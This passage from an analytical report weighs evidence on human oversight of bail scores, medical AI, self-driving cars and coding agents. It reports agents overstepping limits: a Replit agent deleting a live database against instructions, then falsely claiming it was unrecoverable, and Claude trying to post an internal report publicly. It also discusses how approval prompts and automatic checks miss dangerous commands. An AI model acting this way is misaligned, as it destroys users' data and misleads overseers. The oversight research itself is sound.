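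Seeing the score made the judge agree with it slightly more often, in 75.5 percent of cases instead of 69.9 percent, but did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than the judge's, mainly because they would have led to more unnecessary bail. The score recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge required it in about a quarter.

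Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are relative to each other. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail demand is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as freeing someone who then misses a court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as freeing someone who then commits a violent crime. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better. They got similar results with Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, which was also harsher than the judge.

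*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results after a two-year follow-up. The score changed some decisions. Among defendants it rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent were released without cash bail when the score was available, compared with 58 percent when it wasn't. But 28 percent of all defendants in the group with the score were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly either.

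Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If the other 95 percent behave the same way whatever the judge decides, neither a human nor an automated system could prevent much crime by setting bail differently, even with perfect predictions. Perfect predictions could still help avoid unnecessary jail stays.

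A sister trial in Utah shows how much a score's effect depends on the judges who receive it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 cases from four counties. Judges decided these cases online from the charges, the police officer's statement and any criminal history they looked up, and nobody argued for either side. The table gives disagreements between the judge and the recommendation as a share of all cases.

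| | Wisconsin, without score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Wisconsin the judge mostly softened the recommendations, while in about half of all cases in Utah the judges demanded cash bail despite a recommendation to release. Seeing the score made the Utah judges more lenient. Imai and colleagues find that whether this was an improvement depends on values as well as facts. The more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges with the score do better. Under some weightings the data don't favor either arrangement.

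### Which judges override well, and whom they override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city where every judge saw a risk score and could override it for any reason. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges worked shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random.

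They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 percent the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been arrested. This prevents a strict judge from looking skilled just because she released few people. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, they looked at judges who released almost everyone with similar scores and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent.

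The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

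When judges overrode a recommendation to release, the defendants they detained had more prior arrests than those they released as recommended, and were more often male, non-white, homeless or from out of state. When judges overrode a recommendation to detain, the defendants they released had fewer convictions than those they detained as recommended, and more often faced drug or traffic charges. These group differences don't prove that a judge overrode the algorithm because a defendant was homeless or non-white.

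The best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in its data. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the worse judges released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

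The Dane County judge did better than the score partly by being more lenient, since the recommendations would have required bail from many more people. Angelova and colleagues remove that advantage by holding the release rate fixed, so their results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County. A judge can be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk and still do less harm than an algorithm with too strict a cut-off. A court could also reduce that harm by relaxing the cut-off.

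Other evidence from courts mostly suggests that risk scores have improved decisions less than hoped. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to a risk assessment but systematically departed from it, apparently because they also had other goals. As a result, there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider literature and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

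### Breast screening

Results from medicine are more encouraging. In many European breast-screening programs, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software rates the risk of each examination. One radiologist reads those with low or intermediate risk, two read those with high risk, and the software also helps them interpret the images. A person still decides whether to recall each woman, but the AI determines how many radiologists read her images, so the trial is a practical test of deferral.

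With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. If standard practice is two readings per examination, a 44 percent cut leaves about 1.1, so only about one examination in eight could have had a second reader. False positives did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an earlier safety analysis of 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

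Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some tumors would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. According to the panel, there were 12 percent fewer of these with AI support. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse on this measure. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose by 6.7 percentage points. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent.

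The benefit to patients is probably smaller than the rise in detection suggests. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 women had an interval cancer in either group, so a 12 percent reduction is about 0.2 per 1,000, while screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. So if screening had missed the additional cancers, most would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. The panel considers finding them a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage at which treatment works best. That is plausible for many of them, but only longer follow-up can show how many needed treatment. Even if none of them did, the trial would still show that the program could use far fewer readings without missing more cancers.

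The German PRAIM study instead tested AI as a check on radiologists. If a radiologist calls an image normal but the software flags it as suspicious, the software prompts the radiologist to look again and make the final decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they did not recall more women when using AI. The program kept two readers for every examination, so it did not save readings in the way MASAI did.

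PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. If they used it more often for images that already looked suspicious, the AI group would contain more cancers even if the software didn't help find them. But the study is large and took place in ordinary practice, and its results point in the same direction as the randomized trial's. The European panel cites another non-randomized study whose results also point that way, with 17 percent more cancers found, 34 percent less reading work and 32 percent fewer false positives.

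### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

A doctor who has the final say can correct an AI only while she can still find what it misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether that ability declines with AI use. Four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Afterwards, the same doctors worked with the software on some days and without it on others.

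The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), before and after the software arrived. In the three months before, doctors working unaided found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4 percent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

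Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. The paper suggests that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be mainly a loss of attention, which seems more likely than a loss of skill after only three months. The distinction matters to a hospital because practice without AI might restore a lost skill but wouldn't necessarily restore attention.

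The study's design doesn't rule out other explanations, many of which Budzyń and colleagues raise. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record, or the doctors may have worked faster. The study has no data on how long each examination took.

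The examinations with AI give another reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, which is also below the 28.4 percent they had achieved unaided before the software arrived. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, which found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The patients' recorded characteristics don't favor the second explanation, since the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex.

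The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centers where they had initially been highest, as would be expected if those initial rates had been unusually high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination.

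Others read the evidence on colonoscopy more optimistically. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study (by Okumura and colleagues), calls that study's results a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with the software. Doctors could both gain and lose skill, because the software can teach them to see growths they would have missed, but they can also stop looking if they expect it to look for them. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between periods with and without AI.

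If the decline is real, other trials in which the same doctors treat both groups may overstate AI's benefit, because exposure to AI may make the doctors perform worse in the group without it. In the Polish centers, the detection rate was higher with AI (25.3 percent) than in unaided examinations from the same months (22.4 percent), but not higher than in examinations from before AI was introduced.

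### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the vast majority of research shows people can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies then legitimize flawed algorithms and give agencies a false sense of security about adopting them. They also make it easier for vendors and policymakers to escape responsibility for the harm the algorithms do, because a person was supposed to catch the mistakes.

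Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies by requiring them, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it. This is more demanding than much existing law, which only gives an overseer the power to intervene.

The Allegheny hotline is a good counterexample to the claim that people can't provide oversight. Its workers were ordinary public employees under real working conditions, and they compensated for many wrong scores without anyone telling them the tool was faulty. This one success shows that failures of oversight are not inevitable, though it doesn't overturn the large body of contrary research. It is also compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency could use evidence like Allegheny's to defend its system.

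The hotline is a weaker answer to Green's worry about accountability. When staff quietly make up for a tool's errors, managers see fewer bad outcomes and have less reason to look for the fault. The county did disclose the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues say such openness is uncommon. Michigan's unemployment agency is closer to what Green fears, because staff involvement there failed to stop many bad fraud findings.

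A practical objection to his proposal is that the best evidence about oversight comes from using a system. Allegheny could not have known before the launch how its workers would treat wrong scores, though a pilot with planted errors would have given it some idea. Good evidence also takes time. Dane County began its trial in 2017, and the final report is from January 2024. A delay like that does harm if the tool would help people. In Dane County it would have done no harm, because the score turned out to make no difference to the outcomes the county hoped to improve.

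### What the successful arrangements have in common

In the arrangements that worked, the person had information that did not come from the machine. The hotline workers had the call and the original records, and the best judges knew about a defendant's addiction or finances. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study designed to keep radiologists' readings independent of the AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination that the AI rated above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. But extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. The judges who did worse than the algorithm had the same reports as those who did better.

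Having time to use the information probably matters too, though none of these studies varied how much time people had. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that hotline workers had time to inspect the records behind a score. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. That may help explain why so few judges beat the algorithm, but it doesn't explain why some did, since the best judges worked under the same conditions.

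The people who corrected errors also had the authority to disagree, even where disagreeing took some effort. Hotline workers rejected a third of the "mandatory" labels, although each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Judges have far more formal power, but a recommendation can still change how risky it is for them to use it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, possibly because a judge who follows such advice would be blamed less if the defendant commits a crime.

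Public pressure can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon after. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have done little to improve safety.

The breast-screening programs used human attention selectively. MASAI assigned a second radiologist to the riskiest examinations, and PRAIM's software interrupted radiologists only when its assessment conflicted with a finding of "normal". Selection would have helped much less in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the best rule was to show the judge a score only for defendants with high ratings on all three risks, and that this would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage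 point. One likely reason is that defendants with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than those with low scores.

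## Deployed systems in which the machine acts and a person supervises

A judge or a hotline worker can think for a few minutes because nothing happens until they decide. A self-driving car steers and brakes without waiting for anyone, so its supervisor has to notice a mistake and act before the car hits something. Software agents can either stop for their user's approval before each step or carry on while the user watches or does something else.

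### Cars with a watching driver

The Society of Automotive Engineers ranks driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. At levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't need a driver to take over, though companies often put one in the car during testing, as Uber did in Tempe.

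*Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports that test cars from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, had 14 crashes in about 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016. Waymo's simulations predicted seven more crashes, all caused by the automated car, if the test drivers had been unable to take over. By this estimate, the drivers prevented a third of the 21 crashes that would otherwise have happened. The estimate relies on a small number of simulated crashes and on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but estimates for the same trips with and without a supervisor are rare.

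The test drivers prevented one crash for every 300,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 12,000 hours of watching, or about six years of full-time work. They took over far more often than that, usually when no crash was coming, which gave them practice. The owner of a reliable level 2 car may get less practice, because months can pass without the car needing correction.

When something goes wrong, the driver may have only seconds to respond. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of road tests in California, found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control when the automation disengaged, and that reaction times grew as they drove more miles with it. These drivers were trained and their job was to watch, and the figure covers only how quickly they took the controls. Someone who has been reading a message must also look up, find the hazard, work out what it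 will do and choose between braking and steering. If that takes four seconds at 65 miles per hour, the car travels about 115 meters before it begins to slow down.

An earlier warning would help, but the software can give one only if it detects that it is about to fail. When it mistakes a pedestrian for something harmless, nothing triggers a warning. A car that can detect trouble ten seconds ahead can often slow down or pull over by itself, so the driver is needed most when the software is least likely to give a warning.

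### Cars that drive alone

Waymo now accounts for more self-driving miles than any other company in the United States. Its staff can advise a car remotely when its software has trouble determining how to proceed, but nobody monitors each trip ready to brake.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Because three is so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, allowing for chance alone. The estimate for crashes in which an airbag deployed is more precise. There were about 78 of these instead of an expected 435, or 82 percent fewer. Both counts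 include crashes that were someone else's fault.

A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96 percent, and reports reductions of 92 percent in crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent in those with cyclists and motorcyclists.

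The hardest part of these comparisons is establishing how often human drivers crash. Companies must report even light contact involving a self-driving car, while many human drivers never report a scraped bumper. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that supervised test cars drove about 42,000 miles per crash between 2014 and 2017, compared with about 500,000 for ordinary cars, which makes the test cars look 12 times as dangerous. But the most common crash was another car hitting the test car from behind, and 60 percent of the impacts were slight. For Waymo's tests up to 2016, *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* estimates that the automated cars were only 1.3 times as likely as human-driven cars to have a minor crash. The estimate leaves out human crashes that nobody reported.

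Insurance claims offer a check on crash reports, because people have similar reasons to file a claim whether a person or a machine was driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Much of this evidence comes from Waymo or relies on its mileage figures, but crash reports and claims agree, which makes it hard to attribute the whole advantage to a badly chosen benchmark.

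These studies compare driverless cars with ordinary human driving, not with supervised driverless cars. Still, only three serious crashes occurred in 271 million miles, so supervisors could have prevented at most three, and at 25 miles per hour that would have taken nearly 11 million hours of watching. They might also have prevented some of the 78 airbag crashes, though probably not many of those that other drivers caused.

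### The whole industry, and the problem of different roads

Other companies publish less than Waymo. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated a trend for all US cars at level 3 or above. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report a crash if the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA recorded 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Collections that depend on news coverage miss nearly all of these crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found only 75 incidents with self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025.

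Mengesha and colleagues estimate that mileage grew faster than the reports, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Their mileage for 2025 is partly a guess, because the industry association's totals ended in May. They estimated the rest from Waymo's mileage, assuming that Waymo drove either 49 percent of the industry's miles, its share of the known miles, or 68 percent, its share of the crash reports, and then took a middle value. The lower share would give about 4.4 incidents per million miles for 2025 and the higher one about 7.5, so the rate falls either way.

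A falling rate of reports doesn't necessarily mean safer driving, however. Several companies may report the same crash, and most reports concern property damage. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with no more than $1,000 in damage, which would lower the rate even if the cars drove no better. The figures also mix driverless cars with cars that carry a test driver. The average can improve even if no company does, because the safest company's share of the miles may grow.

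NHTSA also collects crash reports for level 2 systems, but not the miles that owners drive with them switched on, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate. Even with those miles, a comparison could mislead because the systems are used on different roads. Suppose ordinary drivers crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million in cities. A level 2 fleet that drives 90 percent of its miles on highways and is exactly as safe as ordinary drivers will have 1.3 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that works only in cities and halves the human rate will have 2. The level 2 fleet will look safer, even though only the driverless fleet reduces crashes.

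One remedy is to compare cars within one city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* mentions that Chen and Shladover compared Uber drivers, supervised test cars and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise within San Francisco. This removes most differences in roads, but companies tend to use test drivers where the software or the route is new, so a higher crash rate among supervised cars wouldn't show that supervision fails. Where mileage data are missing, researchers can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. If intersections account for 10 percent of driverless cars' crashes and 30 percent of human drivers' crashes, driverless cars do relatively well at intersections but could still crash more often overall.

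### What people do with permission prompts

A car can't safely wait for approval in moving traffic, but a software agent that waits usually loses only time, so its maker can require a person to approve each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long did this by default. Before running a command or changing a file, it showed the user a permission prompt with the proposed action. The user then allowed or refused the action, and so made every final decision, at least formally.

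Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, where a turn is a stretch of work before the agent stops. In effect, they move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight, in which they monitor the agent and step in when needed.

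Few of the interruptions seem to be about preventing harm, although Anthropic may be partly right that they are a sign of active monitoring. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent came from users who found Claude slow or excessive. In the interviews reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers did little monitoring in real time. They put more of their effort into planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing its work afterwards.

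Users who keep the prompts approved 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, which they know better than the agent does, while a prompt often requires them to judge a line of code that looks like the ones before it.

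Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A second AI model that automatically checks each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

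The testers caught six commands that the automatic check let through. Adding a person who could also block commands would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, or 943 commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers protecting their own data. But real developers would have to be several times as vigilant as the testers to come close to the automatic check. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions.

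Anthropic's evidence from actual use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the AI took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, perhaps according to the task, and these percentages don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions.

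In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automatic check let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to erase part of that work's history. Anthropic says switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

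### The review load of a small team

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once. Suppose an engineer runs four agents, and each takes 40 actions an hour. The engineer would have 1,280 actions to approve in an eight-hour day. At 15 seconds each, approving them would take five hours and 20 minutes, spread over more than a thousand interruptions.

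If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the agents attempt about four dangerous actions a day. If the engineers caught 13.6 percent of these, as the testers did, they would stop about one every two days. The team would spend two thirds of its working time on reviews and still let most of the dangerous actions through. Reading more carefully would help, but at a minute per action, reviews would take each engineer 21 hours a day.

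### The Replit accident

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, he had repeatedly told it not to change anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

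Nothing forced the agent to follow Lemkin's written instruction. A required confirmation prompt before the deletion would have given him a chance to refuse, but whether he would have refused depends on what the prompt displayed. "Delete all customer records" is easy to refuse, but a technical command with the same effect may mean little to someone who uses an agent because he doesn't write the code himself.

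Separate databases would have protected the records even if he had paid no attention, as long as the agent could not access the live one. The backup limited the harm afterwards. Neither would have helped with an agent that had to change live data, or with one that could delete the backups, as happened in the nine-second deletion that Wang and colleagues recorded.

### Does the design of agents weaken their overseers?

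Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and use agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to do her own work and judge the agent's safety at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them. As she approves one prompt after another, she stops paying attention and eventually loses skill in the way Bainbridge described.

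They also describe one way the damage could spread. Companies may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that discourage questions, and the next users will check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that a tired reader doesn't use them well. They also doubt that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because the training often relies on the approval of users who prefer agreeable answers.

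The testers' refusals fell from 17 to 5 percent, which supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation, developers' own reports and early studies of people who write with AI. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a hypothesis, but it is a plausible risk wherever a company rewards approval without separately checking whether the approved action was right.

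Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, planted errors and a rule that the overseer must not benefit from approving. Several of these have the advantage of not depending on the overseer noticing her own fatigue. Others are less certain to help. They recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, but this didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. They also warn that measuring how long reviewers take and how often they object is a form of workplace surveillance.

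### Amazon's positions

In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs stopped working in one region. According to The Stack, an employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. In 2026, Amazon blamed access controls that an employee had set up wrongly, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can only do damage where it has access. Amazon then made it mandatory for a colleague to review access to live systems.

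In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon denied reports that senior engineers now had to approve changes made with AI, but it promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site in internal documents, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

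Amazon says that only one of the failures involved AI, and that in that case an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A person had therefore already made the final decision. A senior engineer might have known the wiki was out of date, but one who checked the advice against the same wiki would have approved it. Senior review also takes time. One engineer told Fortune (2026) that the time saved by having cheaper staff write code with AI is lost when a senior colleague has to fix it.

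In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on human approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he still recommends using human review "judiciously, where you absolutely need it." A colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems fits that advice, because it happens rarely and a great deal depends on it.

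For everything else, Amazon gives each agent its own identity, caps its permissions and bans it from destructive actions. It also holds the person who deployed the agent responsible for what it does. This may make people more careful about the access they grant, but it can also make them a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for an action they couldn't have prevented.

### Approval, limits and reversible actions

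Unlike approval, limits work as well on the thousandth action as on the first. But they also block useful actions, since an agent that can't touch live systems can't repair them. Users who find the limits annoying remove them. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Agents can also look for ways around a limit. Brandwine says that an agent without permission to delete a database may try to do it another way, and that explaining the reason for the ban gives much better results.

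Making actions reversible reduces the need to catch mistakes in advance. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files within a project without any check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Some harms cannot be undone. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked this, but if it hadn't, deleting the page later would not have removed any copies that others had made.

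Human review is most useful for the few actions that a company can neither forbid nor undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents took appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the hypothetical team's agents would take about 31 irreversible actions a day, or ten per engineer. Each engineer could spend five minutes reviewing each action and finish in under an hour. If all four of the day's dangerous actions were among the 31, reviewers should refuse one in eight of the actions they see instead of one in 1,000. Reviewers tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

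The arrangement depends on picking out the right actions for review. Anthropic used Claude to classify actions as irreversible, and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Any dangerous step the rule misses takes effect without review. Some steps are harmless alone but harmful together, such as reading a password and then sending a file to an outside address. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This would make such combinations easier to see, provided that nothing leaves the company's systems before the user has reviewed the changes.

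Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment and the small-team calculation both support it for routine steps. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves.
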